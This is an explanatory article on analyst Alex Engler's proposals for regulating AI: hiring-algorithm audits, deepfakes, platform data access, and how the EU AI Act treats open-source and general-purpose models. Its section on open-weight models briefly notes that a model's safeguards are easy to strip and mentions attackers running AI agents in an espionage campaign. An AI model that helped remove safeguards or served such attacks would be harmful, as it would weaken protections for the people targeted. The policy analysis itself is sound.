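# Alex Engler on the EU AI Act and regulating open-source AI

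## Engler's background and his first proposals, 2019 to 2021

Alex C. Engler is an American data scientist who wrote about regulating artificial intelligence (AI) at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, from 2019 until 2023, when he took a post in the White House. Much of his work there concerned the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (EU AI Act). The European Commission proposed the law in April 2021, and it has been in force since August 2024. Engler held that law should govern the uses of AI that affect people's lives, such as hiring and lending, and that the regulators who already know each field should do most of the regulating. He reached this view by studying particular systems, especially the software that employers use to screen job applicants.

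Engler had earlier worked for ten years as a data scientist in policy organisations, including the research group MDRC, the Urban Institute and the Congressional Research Service, according to Stiftung Mercator, a German foundation that later gave him a fellowship. He also designed a master's degree in data science and public policy at Georgetown University and ran a similar one at the University of Chicago, according to *Alex Engler*, a profile by the Washington technology think tank ITIF.

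At the Urban Institute, Engler worked with a tax model that researchers had been running once per analysis. Cloud computing let them run it many times and compare many variants of the 2017 tax cuts, which, he told the McCourt School of Public Policy, "lets you ask a fundamentally different question." He later urged policy analysts to learn what such methods make possible. He also warned of their limits in a 2020 guide to claims about AI and the coronavirus, where he advised readers to look first to subject-matter experts and to distrust the accuracy figures that developers advertise.

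From October 2021 to March 2022 he took leave from Brookings for two fellowships in Europe. In Berlin he helped set up a data science degree at the Hertie School and studied data analysis in the German federal government. In Brussels he worked on the AI Act at the Centre for European Policy Studies while the EU's legislators were negotiating it.

### The Commission's 2021 proposal

The draft AI Act tied legal duties to an AI system's purpose. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* starts with bans on harmful subliminal manipulation, exploiting the vulnerabilities of children or disabled people, social scoring by public authorities and, with exceptions, live biometric identification by police in public places.

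High-risk systems were legal, but most of the duties applied to them. Some were safety components of products that already needed outside checks, such as medical devices. The others were stand-alone systems for uses listed in an annex, including hiring and scoring exams. Providers of high-risk systems had to meet requirements on data quality, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and security before sale. They also had to enter the stand-alone systems in a public EU database. For most uses in the annex, providers would check their own compliance.

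The draft set a lighter requirement, disclosure, for chatbots, emotion recognition and deepfakes. It placed no new obligations on spam filters or video games, two examples given in the European Parliament's summary of the draft, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). Fines could reach €30 million or 6% of annual turnover, whichever was higher, according to *The EU's new regulation on artificial intelligence* (2021), a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox.

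No duties applied to a model as such. For example, according to a Lawfare article, a spam filter that uses Bayesian statistics would face no new requirements, but a Bayesian network that sorts emergency-room patients probably would.

Engler had been thinking along these lines since the Commission's white paper of February 2020, which preceded the draft. In *The European Commission considers new regulations and enforcement for "high-risk" AI*, published by Brookings, he asked whether audits would slow the spread of pseudoscientific hiring software, whether compulsory reporting would expose an algorithm that allocates health care unfairly, and whether stricter testing would have protected Tesla's cars from stickers that trick them into dangerous speeds. He also noted that American civil rights, disability and credit law already applied to many such systems, and doubted that the agencies in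 charge had staff who could evaluate a model. Hiring was the field where he worked through these questions in detail.

### Hiring algorithms

His first piece for Brookings, in October 2019, was about HireVue, a company whose software had by then assessed more than a million video interviews. The software scored candidates on their words, tone of voice, and facial and body movements. HireVue's chief psychologist had told the Washington Post that facial actions could make up 29% of the score.

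In *For some employment algorithms, disability discrimination by default*, published by Brookings, Engler explained how such a score can shut out disabled people without anyone intending it. The developer trains a model on interviews with current employees and on their later results, for instance in sales. The model learns to favor traits the good performers share, perhaps a certain pace of speech or a habit of leaning forward. A candidate with a speech impairment may sell just as well, but the signs of that talent look different and rarely appear in the training data, so they don't raise the candidate's score. The candidate ends up near the middle of the ranking, which is too low because employers turn down most applicants. A developer could in principle collect interviews with successful employees who have many different disabilities, but HireVue would have had to do so for more than 200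 separate models.

Engler based this argument on how the software works. He had no figures on rejected applicants, and he acknowledged in 2021 that nobody had yet studied the effects of employment algorithms systematically, because the systems are proprietary. He did not assume that people choose better, citing a meta-analysis of 28 studies that found no change in hiring discrimination against African Americans over 25 years, and he thought that well-built algorithms could reduce bias. But he doubted that the market would reward anyone for building them well, because careful work on fairness costs money and clients cannot easily tell vendors apart when all of them advertise unbiased models. Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas, who surveyed the public statements of 18 vendors with two colleagues, reported in Brookings' *Challenges for mitigating bias in algorithmic hiring* that the industry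 rarely discloses its methods.

In 2019 Engler asked companies to publish audit results. In March 2021 he compared two outside audits in Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*. For one of them, HireVue had hired the auditing firm ORCAA, which read the documentation of a single assessment and talked with staff and outside groups about improvements, but did not analyse HireVue's data or test its models. Engler wrote that HireVue then misrepresented the audit in a press release and required readers of the full text to accept a nondisclosure agreement.

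Pymetrics, which makes game-like tests for job applicants, gave researchers at Northeastern University its source code and data. They examined seven models, some chosen at random, and used synthetic data to test whether the company's process would catch a bad model. They kept the right to publish, and Pymetrics paid them through a grant that arrived before the results. But they confirmed only that the process met the legal standard, and they gave no bias statistics for finished models. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021), the published account, was co-written by Frida Polli, a founder of Pymetrics, so Engler's better example was produced jointly with the audited company.

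From the comparison he drew up a list of what an audit should contain:

- The auditor is paid before reporting, has no other financial tie to the company and is free to publish.
- The auditor sees a representative sample of models, with direct access to data, code or the trained models, and does not assume good faith.
- The review covers how the company collected its data, which ready-made components it built on, and what the model predicts. Total sales, for example, may reflect who received the best leads.
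- The report gives specific statistics for subgroups, including overlapping ones such as Black women, and says how soon the company should repeat the audit.

Engler compared algorithm auditing with financial accounting, because a list alone does not ensure that anyone follows it. Accountants who approve false books risk lawsuits and their reputations, and he pointed to the damage Ernst & Young suffered after missing an alleged $2 billion fraud at its client Wirecard. Professional standards also set a minimum for what accountants must check. Auditors of algorithms faced none of these pressures. Victims seldom learned that software had treated them unfairly, and companies did not fail because their models discriminated. Since vendors also chose and paid their auditors, lenient auditors would win the business.

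The R Street Institute (2023), a free-market think tank, rejected the comparison with accounting, arguing that a ledger either adds up or does not, whereas no scientific measure determines the right amount of privacy or safety in an algorithm. That is a fair point about the final verdict, but most of Engler's list concerns access, sampling and independence, which an outsider can check without deciding what fairness means. The objection applies more strongly to the choice of a statistic.

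For example, suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for a job, and the software passes 100 of the men (50%) and 84 of the women (42%). The ratio of the rates is 42/50, or 0.84. American regulators have long used the rule of thumb that a ratio below four fifths, or 0.8, suggests unlawful discrimination, so the software meets their standard. Suppose also that 100 people in each group would have done the job well, and that the software passed 80 of those men but only 50 of those women. Among capable applicants, the ratio is 50/80, or 0.625. The gap doesn't show in the overall figures because the software also passed 34 of the less suitable women and only 20 of the less suitable men.

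Engler wanted auditors to report measures of this kind, known as equal opportunity, alongside the selection rates. But past bias in hiring affects these measures, because an employer learns who does well only among the people it hired.

The four-fifths ratio fails almost entirely to detect discrimination against people with disabilities. Suppose ten of the 400 applicants have a speech impairment, all ten could do the job, and the software rejects every one. The ratio is still 0.84. In May 2022 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces workplace discrimination law, issued guidance under which each of the ten could have a case if they can do the job with the accommodations the law requires. Engler welcomed this stricter standard in Brookings' *The EEOC wants to make AI hiring fairer for people with disabilities*. One of the agency's examples was a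 personality test that includes questions about optimism and so screens out qualified people with depression. He also raised the problem of applicants who give up on an inaccessible test and may never be counted in the statistics.

In a similar later complaint, the American Civil Liberties Union challenged the hiring assessments of Aon, a consulting firm, on behalf of an autistic applicant. According to Tech Policy Press' *When Algorithms Learn to Discriminate*, the complaint alleged that nobody had programmed Aon's personality test to detect disability and that the bias lay in the test's statistical patterns.

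Engler took his findings to the EEOC at a hearing on 31 January 2023. Another witness, Venkatasubramanian (2023), in *Testimony of Suresh Venkatasubramanian*, spoke of the "tremendous hype" around hiring tools. In *Testimony of Alex C. Engler*, Engler asked the commissioners to look beyond hiring to job advertising, task allocation, wage setting, promotion and dismissal; to enforce the whole range of AI principles, including disclosure, as far as their powers allowed; and to build the agency's own capacity to audit systems by hiring data scientists and acquiring employment software to test, much as the National Institute of Standards and Technology tests face recognition. He cited the AI Act as a model because it would require developers to give regulators data and documentation.

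His 2021 paper had also identified a gap in the EEOC's guidelines on employee selection. A vendor could defend a tool with discriminatory effects by showing that it predicts performance. Because machine-learning tools are built to predict, this defence would nearly always be available.

Little of this programme has survived at the federal level. The EEOC removed its AI guidance from its website in January 2025, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact cases, which challenge practices that disadvantage a group and do not require proof of intent. The disability statute is unchanged, and applicants can still sue.

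Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use such tools to get a yearly independent audit and publish the selection-rate ratios by sex and race. The law does not cover disability or most of what Engler wanted auditors to examine. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation, while the Comptroller's own auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. Engler had predicted a similar result for audits without a determined regulator behind them, though his own plan relied on an agency whose priorities change with the presidency.

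Two 2021 Brookings papers dealt with other software that sorts people. *Enrollment algorithms are contributing to the crises of higher education* describes how colleges predict each applicant's chance of enrolling, then search for the set of scholarship offers that brings in the most students or tuition. Engler warned that this tends to lower aid and may draw in students who cannot afford to finish. In *Why President Biden should ban affective computing in federal law enforcement*, he proposed an executive order against software that infers emotion or deceit from faces, bodies and voices, citing a Canadian border-agency trial in which one such system failed to detect lies reliably.

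### Disclosure, deepfakes and platform data

For harms that do not come from a decision about a person, Engler proposed giving people more information. His simplest proposal, in Brookings' *The case for AI transparency requirements* (2020), was to require disclosure when people are interacting with software. An attentive person could still recognise a chatbot then, but few people have the time to try. Companies also had a reason not to disclose their chatbots. In one randomised experiment, undisclosed chatbots outsold inexperienced salespeople, but disclosure cut the chatbots' sales by 80%.

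California already required disclosure of bots used to sell something or to try to influence an election, but it exempted social media platforms. Engler wanted a federal law that applied to companies and political campaigns, required platforms to take reasonable steps to label bots, and let the Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Election Commission impose fines. He conceded that it would not stop foreign propagandists. The draft AI Act, published the following year, contained a similar duty to tell people when they are dealing with a machine.

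Deepfakes, which are realistic synthetic images, audio or video, posed a harder problem because their makers often mean to deceive. In Brookings' *Fighting deepfakes when detection fails* (November 2019), Engler argued that automated detection would work for only a few years. He based this on how generative adversarial networks, then a leading technique for making fakes, are trained. A generator produces images, a discriminator classifies them as real or fake, and the generator improves until its images usually pass as real. A deepfake detector does the same job as the discriminator, so a forger can train a generator against a published detector. After researchers found that people in deepfakes blinked unnaturally, deepfakes with natural blinking appeared within months. Engler guessed that the best fakes would be indistinguishable from real footage within a decade.

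He therefore called for public funding for tools that would still work against a perfect fake. Reverse video search would let a journalist find the original footage behind an altered clip, and a register of authentic recordings would let news agencies prove that theirs came first. He also advised researchers to stop publishing detection models openly and to share them through a trusted intermediary. This advice was an exception to his later defence of open-source AI.

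Detection has declined much as he expected, though it has not collapsed. In a contest that Facebook ran soon afterwards, the best model scored about 83% on the company's own test data and 65% on unfamiliar real-world videos, according to In Event of Moon Disaster's *Can Tech Save Us From Deepfakes?*. Open-source video detectors scored about half as well on Deepfake-Eval-2024, a benchmark built from fakes that circulated in 2024, as on older benchmarks, its makers reported in 2025. Most image generators no longer train against a discriminator. The US Take It Down Act of May 2025 does not rely on detectors. It makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made images, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim.

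In the deepfake paper, Engler also called for social media companies to open their data to social scientists, and he developed the point in early 2021 in response to the EU's draft Digital Services Act. The draft required the largest platforms to assess their own risks and pay for an independent audit. As in hiring, he saw that auditors have reason to please a platform that chooses and pays them. But Article 31 also gave vetted academics a right to platform data. In Brookings' *Platform data access is a lynchpin of the EU's Digital Services Act*, he argued that the other checks depended on this right, because a company or its auditor would be more careful if a university team with the same data could publicly refute them.

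He thought platforms might hand over incomplete data and researchers would rarely be able to tell, so he wanted the compulsory audit to check for this too. He also thought few university departments could protect private posts and viewing histories from skilled hackers, so he proposed secure central facilities like those where the US Census Bureau gives researchers access to its records.

The right became Article 40 of the final law, but it took years to work. In *Finally, Access*, Ohme and Seiling (2026) distinguish between access to publicly available data and vetted researchers' access to non-public data, such as logs of what users were shown. Engler had singled out the lack of such data in 2021, noting that outsiders could see which tweets people shared but not which ones they saw and ignored. The rules for vetted access took effect only on 29 October 2025, according to Agence Europe's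 *DSA* (2025). In December 2025 the EU fined X €120 million, including €40 million for failing to give researchers data.

After 18 months on a pilot with the Commission and national regulators, researchers still found that platforms have little incentive to cooperate, that academics are far weaker than the companies they study, and that the procedures are slow (*Research opportunities and challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act*, December 2025). They recommended, among other things, public funding for independent research infrastructure, similar to what Engler had proposed almost five years earlier. In *Why Better Platform Data Won't Show Regulators What They Need to See*, Stravato Emes (2026) argues that even a fully cooperative platform would leave regulators without a critical category of evidence.

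## Open-source and general-purpose models in the AI Act, 2021 to 2026

Data scientists do much of their work with open-source software, which anyone may freely download, use and change. In *How open-source software shapes AI policy*, published by Brookings in August 2021, Engler argued that policymakers had overlooked this software. The Commission's draft of the AI Act, released four months earlier, did not address it.

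Engler thought open-source tools did a lot of good. Ready-made code lets people without advanced mathematics use current algorithms, and free packages such as IBM's AI Fairness 360 help busy engineers check for bias. Scientists can check one another's results more easily when they run the same code. He acknowledged that the same convenience helps people who make deepfakes or plan cyberattacks.

Engler took a less favourable view of open source's effect on competition. Google and Facebook had released the two leading deep learning tools, TensorFlow and PyTorch, but their employees still did most of the core work on them. The companies benefited from outsiders' research and from a supply of engineers already trained on their systems, and the tools' default settings became standards without the agreement of any official body. Engler called talk of "democratizing" technology euphemistic in this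 case. A year later, when the EU considered regulating open-source models, he put far more weight on how such models could weaken large companies.

### The Council's draft

The Commission had attached duties to specific uses of AI, so a model that could serve many purposes had none until someone put it to a regulated use. Legislators called such models general-purpose AI (GPAI). Examples were GPT-3, which generates text, and Stable Diffusion, which generates images. In November 2021 the Slovenian presidency of the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate, proposed a clause confirming that GPAI had no duties of its own. In May 2022 the French presidency replaced it with a clause that gave GPAI such duties.

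The French text, the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), covered any GPAI system that "may be used" as a high-risk system or as part of one, and its definition expressly included open-source software. Developers would have had to manage risks, govern their training data, write documentation and instructions, and meet standards of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They would also have had to check their own compliance, keep the documentation for ten years and help the companies that built on their models. Almost any language model can sort job applications, which is a high-risk use, so nearly every GPAI developer would have had these duties.

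The draft exempted small and medium-sized companies. A larger developer was also exempt if it excluded all high-risk uses in the model's instructions, acted in good faith, and had no sufficient reason to expect misuse. If it learned of statistically significant misuse, it had to take all necessary measures to prevent further misuse.

### The case for exempting open-source release

In *The EU's attempt to regulate open-source AI is counterproductive* (Brookings, August 2022), Engler criticized the inclusion of open-source models in the AI Act. He first argued that it would expose developers who put a model online for free to legal liability. They would have to worry about how regulators in each member state read the law. They might also face lawsuits, because a company whose product caused a disaster could try to shift the blame to the people who built the underlying model. Engler thought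 that many developers would respond by releasing nothing. This was a prediction, as he cited no such lawsuit and no developer who had held back a model.

He also thought the duties would add little protection, because the Act already covered dangerous uses. A company selling hiring software would have the same obligations whether it built on a free model or a commercial one.

The drawbacks, however, seemed large to Engler. Training a leading GPAI model could cost many millions of dollars. Google had released its language model BERT and OpenAI had released GPT-2, but he expected companies to release less as their models became more valuable. That left a few independent efforts, such as the research group EleutherAI and BLOOM, a 46-language model that more than 900 researchers developed on a French government supercomputer. Without them, large companies would have more influence over how AI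 developed.

Researchers would lose as well. They had used open models to study bias, compare how reliably models write code, and measure the carbon emissions from training. An API lets customers send data to a model and get answers back, but it does not let researchers examine the model itself. Engler doubted that companies' own researchers could replace this work, recalling that Timnit Gebru had lost her job at Google in a conflict over criticism of the company's language models.

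Engler found two exemptions in the draft that might have helped open-source developers, but he considered both inadequate. The first covered models used only in research and development, but open-source developers mostly want people to use what they build. The second required developers to ban misuse and prevent it. A company that offers a model through an API can close a customer's account, but nobody can supervise a model that strangers have downloaded, so this exemption would in practice have favoured closed models. Engler did not mention the exemption for smaller companies, which would have protected many start-ups, though it was unclear how it would apply to a loose collaboration such as BLOOM.

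According to a note under the essay, Google is a general, unrestricted donor to Brookings, and the views are the author's own. Google released models and also sold access to them, so its interest in the question was mixed.

The essay led to an argument on Twitter, which the technology news site VentureBeat reported. Emily Bender, a professor of linguistics at the University of Washington, said she had not studied the Act and could not judge it as regulation. Her strongest point was that only the people who collect training data can document it thoroughly. She considered a ban on commercial products built on poorly documented models, which would leave liability with the sellers. But such a ban would not stop private individuals from downloading a model such as GPT-4chan, trained on posts from the forum 4chan, and flooding other sites with toxic text.

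Engler replied that he favoured regulation and wanted to exempt only releasing a model. Any regulated use of the model would remain under the Act. He told VentureBeat that developers could still release their models outside the EU, and that a model could meet every requirement and still be used for harm. Spammers already made fake accounts with browser-automation software that had been public for at least 20 years.

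These replies address Bender's point about misuse better than the one about documentation. A developer can describe its training data even if it can't control later users, and the final Act requires open-source developers to provide such a description.

### Making the model move

Engler based his alternative to the Council's draft on the fact that several organisations often build one AI system together. In a report with Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies, he described seven such arrangements. In one, a vendor sells colleges software for setting tuition prices, and the software trains a model on each college's own data. The vendor never sees the data and the college has little access to the code, so neither may be able to show that the system meets the law's requirements. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, helped fund the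 report.

In *Reconciling the AI Value Chain with the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), Engler and Renda argued that responsibility should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", legal scholar Guido Calabresi's term for the party best able to identify and reduce a risk. With general-purpose AI (GPAI), there may be no single company that fits. The original developer understands the model but cannot foresee every use, while the downstream developer that turns it into a product knows the use but cannot examine a model behind an API. Engler and Renda recommended that the Act discourage API access for high-risk uses without banning it. They also proposed documentation and a voluntary code of conduct for GPAI developers, and an exemption for open-source release.

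Engler went further in *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move*, published in November 2022. He argued that a developer that wanted to sell its model for hiring, medicine or any other high-risk use should have to give the downstream developer the trained model itself, along with documentation of the data and training. The downstream developer could then attack the model to find its failures, remove parts of it, design its own measures of performance and run as many tests as it wanted. Access through an API rules out most of these methods and makes thorough testing expensive, because providers charge by the amount of data.

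He favored passing full responsibility downstream because of this access. The company that decides how to use the model could evaluate it, so regulators could hold that company to all the requirements instead of dividing them. The same rule could cover every pre-trained model in high-risk use, so legislators would not need to define GPAI.

However, a company that holds a model may still lack the skill or the computers to find its faults. Engler and Renda had noted that some systems need so much hardware that they are hard to adapt even when nominally open. A small hiring firm that received one of the largest models might take on all the legal risk and learn little more than it would through an API.

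The plan also dealt only with commercial use. Engler used the term "proliferation harms" for harmful noncommercial uses of widely available models, such as making non-consensual pornography, harassing others or spreading disinformation. "There is no intervention at the model level that can prevent these harms," he wrote. He admitted that his proposal would probably make them "mildly worse" because it encouraged models to circulate. To address them, he looked to content moderation by platforms and laws like the Digital Services Act.

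OpenAI released ChatGPT later that month, and by February 2023 Engler had changed his position somewhat. In *Early thoughts on regulating generative AI like ChatGPT*, published by Brookings, he considered it reasonable to require risk management from companies that profit from the largest models. They could filter training data, as OpenAI had done when it removed violent and sexual images for its image generator DALL-E 2. They could also review a model's output and suspend users who repeatedly ask for banned material. He expected such measures to stop some misuse, as content moderation does, but he still excluded open-source release from the proposed duties.

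This advice does not fit well with his plan from the previous November. A developer can review outputs and suspend users only while it runs the model itself. Losing that control poses little danger when a hospital receives the model under contract, but open release lets anyone use the model without that control.

### The final rules

In December 2022 the Council adopted a negotiating position that left the exact requirements for general-purpose AI to later implementing acts. Bitkom (2022), the German digital industry association, objected that legislators should settle such an important question themselves. Open-source groups lobbied during the final negotiations, and their coalition paper, EleutherAI's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, cites Engler's essay. The software-hosting company GitHub warned in *How to get AI regulation right for open source* (2023) that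 the Act might treat open-source projects as if they were commercial products.

They got part of what they wanted. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, the Act exempts AI systems under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk, banned or subject to disclosure rules, as chatbots and deepfakes are. *The EU AI Act* (2024), by the law firm Orrick, calls the exception "surprisingly limited". The exception is still close to Engler's principle, since the same obligations apply to a free hiring system as to a paid one.

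The Act departs from that principle by regulating models as well. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, the provider of a GPAI model must:

- document its training, testing and evaluation for the authorities;
- give downstream developers enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own duties;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

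Open-source developers are exempt from the two documentation duties, but they still need the copyright policy and the summary. To qualify, they must let anyone use, change and distribute the model, and must publish its parameters, its architecture and information on its use. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that they may not charge for the model.

The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", a class meant for the most capable models. Under Article 51 of the Act, the law presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). This is 100 times the threshold above which the Commission generally treats a model as GPAI. A developer whose model exceeds the 10²⁵ threshold can argue that it is not among the most capable, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold. Developers of models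 in this class, open or closed, must evaluate them, including with simulated attacks. They must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The Commission has had the power to fine GPAI providers since August 2026.

### An example: screening cover letters

A company in Lyon might train an American developer's language model further on cover letters and sell the result to employers as a screening tool. Hiring is a high-risk use, so under all four sets of rules the Lyon company would have to meet the requirements for high-risk systems, though the EU has postponed those in the final Act. The rules differ mainly in what they require of the American developer.

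| Rules | The American developer's duties |
|---|---|
| Commission proposal, 2021 | None, because it supplied a model without a specific high-risk purpose. |
| Council draft, May 2022 | Risk management, data governance, documentation, accuracy and security; a compliance check and registration; help for the Lyon company. None if the developer is small or medium-sized, or has validly excluded high-risk uses. |
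| Engler's plan, November 2022 | To hand over the trained model with documentation of its data and training. Responsibility then passes to Lyon. |
| Final Act, as amended in 2026 | The four GPAI duties, and a written agreement with Lyon on information and technical access. Further safety duties if the model has systemic risk. |

Changing the model does not by itself make the Lyon company a GPAI provider. The Commission treats a company that modifies a model as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the original took 6 × 10²⁴ operations, the Lyon company would have to use more than 2 × 10²⁴ to count as a provider, which is far more than it takes to adapt a model for use with cover letters.

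The European Commission's *Article 25*, which the EU amended in 2026, contains the rules closest to Engler's model transfer. If Lyon had instead converted a finished product, such as a general chatbot, into a hiring tool, the chatbot's provider would have to disclose known limitations and failure modes and give "targeted technical access, including for testing and validation". The provider can avoid this by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Lyon would then have full responsibility without the help, which is the situation Engler wanted to prevent. The article does not require any developer to hand over its model.

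Releasing the model openly would change the American developer's position less than Engler wanted. Article 25 exempts makers of open-source components from the written agreement, but the exemption does not cover GPAI models. Read literally, the article requires an agreement even with a developer that owes the Lyon provider no documentation under Article 53. Engler and Renda would have made the Lyon provider solely responsible.

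### Open-weight models and misuse

Engler was thinking of pornography, harassment and disinformation when he wrote that no model-level measure could prevent misuse. The debate has since widened to include cyberattacks and biological weapons, and now centres on open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public even if their data and code are not.

The think tank Centre for Future Generations argues for stricter rules on such models in its *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*. Nobody can recall a model's weights after release. Removing a model's safeguards takes little skill or money, and thousands of models without them are available on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. There is no common standard for when release is safe, so one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. The think tank wants developers to provide stronger evidence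 of safety as models become more capable. For the riskiest models, it suggests letting only vetted researchers download the weights.

Much of this evidence supports Engler. If anyone can remove a model's safeguards, requiring developers to build them in achieves little once the model is released. The Centre for Future Generations concedes that newer techniques, such as "unlearning" dangerous abilities and tamper-resistant designs, may not withstand determined adversaries. It also accepts that perfect safeguards in some models would not protect Europe from attackers who use foreign or older models. Like Engler, it therefore wants defences outside the model, including incident monitoring and better-protected infrastructure.

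But his claim does not account for the decision to release a model. The think tank mentions an espionage campaign that Anthropic uncovered, in which attackers used AI agents against major targets. The agents ran on Anthropic's closed model, so the company could detect the attackers and cut them off, though only after the attacks had begun. The developer of a downloaded model could not have detected the attackers or cut them off.

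The benefit of withholding a model's weights depends on the harm. The think tank cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about three months. Three months may be enough to repair some of the software flaws that a new model can find. That delay makes no difference to harassment or fake pornography, for which older models are good enough. Controlling data may also work better against weapons than against these abuses. The specialised data needed to adapt a model for weapons are often harder to obtain than the model, while anyone can collect abusive posts or photographs of a neighbour. Engler's claim is therefore stronger for the harms he listed than for the ones that now dominate the debate.

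*Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, from the venture capital firm a16z, opposes restrictions on open release, arguing that free tools make it cheaper to start a company and that public code lets security researchers look for flaws. The security argument is less convincing for model weights than for ordinary software, because billions of numbers are much harder to inspect than code.

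Engler was right that companies would become less willing to release their best models, at least in the United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep theirs closed. He did not foresee that two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Alibaba, the maker of Qwen, would come to dominate the use of open-weight models. The Centre for Future Generations warns that Europe could exchange one dependency for another. A European firm can run Qwen on its own computers without anyone's permission, but it relies on Alibaba for the next version. Engler described a similar situation in 2021, when engineers everywhere could use TensorFlow but Google's employees decided what went into it.

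## The Act's reach abroad and transatlantic cooperation, 2021 to 2026

After the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in 2018, many websites began asking all their visitors, not just Europeans, for consent to cookies and data processing, because running one procedure was simpler than running two. Other countries then passed similar privacy laws, partly because multinational companies opposed any rule that would conflict with the procedures they had just standardised. Anu Bradford, a legal scholar, named this kind of influence the Brussels Effect. It is de facto when companies change their practices worldwide, and de jure when other governments change their laws.

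European officials hoped the AI Act would have the same influence, and some gave this as a reason to pass it quickly. In *The EU AI Act will have global impact* (Brookings, June 2022), Engler used the privacy example but expected the AI Act to have much less influence.

### When one version is cheaper than two

Engler reasoned that a company selling in the EU has to meet EU rules there, and will follow them elsewhere too if that costs less than keeping a separate version for other markets. Only the extra cost outside Europe matters to this decision, so a company may apply some rules worldwide and others only in the EU.

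Suppose a company screens résumés with 60 models, ten of them for jobs in the EU. A record-keeping system costs €100,000 to build and almost nothing to run, so once it is built, the company saves little by switching it off outside Europe. Testing and human oversight cost €20,000 per model. Extending them to the other 50 models would cost €1 million, which the company will avoid if running separate procedures for EU and non-EU jobs costs less.

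This is roughly what Engler expected from custom hiring software. Its developers already build a new model for each job opening, and often for each language, so making separate versions takes little extra work. He thought they might keep records everywhere but would often skip careful data cleaning, testing and human oversight where no regulator could check.

He expected LinkedIn to behave differently. Its algorithms place job advertisements and recommend candidates using data from a network of users that has no clear borders. A change made for Europe would therefore affect the whole site. LinkedIn and its owner, Microsoft, would also resist any country that proposed conflicting rules, which would make such rules less likely to pass. Here Engler predicted both a de facto and a de jure effect. (Microsoft is a general, unrestricted donor to Brookings.)

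For website chatbots, the Act required only a notice that the visitor was talking to software. Adding one is trivial, so Engler expected companies to show it to visitors everywhere. Phone apps could differ, since companies often make separate versions for each country. He considered this effect of the Act visible but minor.

The case for a Brussels Effect seemed clearest for medical devices, vehicles and other manufactured products, because a second production line is expensive and needs its own tests. Engler agreed that manufacturers would mostly adopt the EU's rules worldwide, but he doubted that the EU would write those rules alone. The Act left the technical detail to European standards bodies, chiefly CEN and CENELEC, which have worked closely with the international bodies ISO and IEC for decades. Foreign manufacturers could argue for their preferred rules in these bodies, and foreign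 governments could do so through diplomatic talks.

Engler gave medical technology as an example in a debate recorded in Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *The Brussels effect* (2022). The United States makes more of it than any other country, and the EU is its largest export market. He said American manufacturers had partly met and partly influenced European standards, and had come through an overhaul of the EU's device rules that he thought would matter more than the AI Act. He conceded that whether this counted as a Brussels Effect depended on the definition.

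Engler was less comfortable with standards bodies when the subject was hiring, education or finance. In the same debate, he said that bodies dominated by private companies should not decide what fairness or accuracy means in those areas, and suggested that a central EU board or a group of national regulators do so instead. Vendors of hiring software can help write their own rules through the same open process that lets an American manufacturer comment on a standard for scanners.

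Engler advised the EU to take its time. Officials argued that European companies would adapt first and then have an advantage when other countries adopted the same rules. If few countries did, there would be no such advantage.

### A stronger forecast

Two months later, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, concluded that both kinds of effect were likely for parts of the Act. They too considered the cost of separate versions, along with four other conditions: a large market served by multinational companies, rules stricter than those elsewhere, regulators able to enforce them, and customers who keep buying when compliance makes a product more expensive or worse. They expected companies to apply the EU's rules abroad for medical devices, some worker-management systems and certain legal technology. They thought this less likely for credit scoring,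 because its markets are more regional. They estimated that high-risk systems made up 5–15% of the EU's AI market, so even a strong effect would leave most AI products unaffected.

The forecasts for these cases are similar. In the debate, Markus Anderljung wondered whether he and Engler agreed on everything except how to summarise it. He also thought the EU could wait, since no other government was about to pass anything comparable.

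They did differ on large general-purpose models. Siegmann and Anderljung thought that some rules would force developers to make changes early in building a system, so keeping a separate European version would mean maintaining two versions from that point on. A company that can comply by adding a filter to a finished model can make a European version cheaply, but one that has to retrain the model will probably sell the compliant version everywhere. Anderljung added that the EU could weaken its own influence by requiring companies to train on local data, because they would then need a European version in any case.

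Siegmann and Anderljung also differed from Engler on which foreign laws show a Brussels Effect. They included laws that a country copies from the Act because it seems well made. Engler set such imitation aside and looked at commercial pressure, where companies that already follow EU rules want other governments to match them. A Korean law modelled on the EU's is therefore evidence of a Brussels Effect by Siegmann and Anderljung's definition, but whether it is by Engler's depends on why Korea passed it.

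### From alignment to divergence

Engler had worried about a gap between European and American rules before the Commission published its draft. In Brookings' *6 developments that will define AI governance in 2021* (2021), he warned that strict EU rules could create a digital boundary for services such as hiring software. His six developments were:

- regulation of AI by US federal agencies;
- rules for the government's own use of AI;
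- a new White House office to coordinate AI policy;
- more money for AI research;
- the EU's AI legislation;
- the EU's Digital Services Act.

Most of the developments Engler expected were already scheduled, and most of them happened. The White House opened its AI office in January 2021, and the European Commission published its proposed AI Act that April. The National Science Foundation planned 15 AI research institutes and had funded 19 by early 2023. Federal agencies published lists of the AI they used, though later than planned. The Digital Services Act became law in 2022, but access to platform data under the law came late. Engler was wrong that the AI Act might need the approval of every EU government, since a qualified majority was enough.

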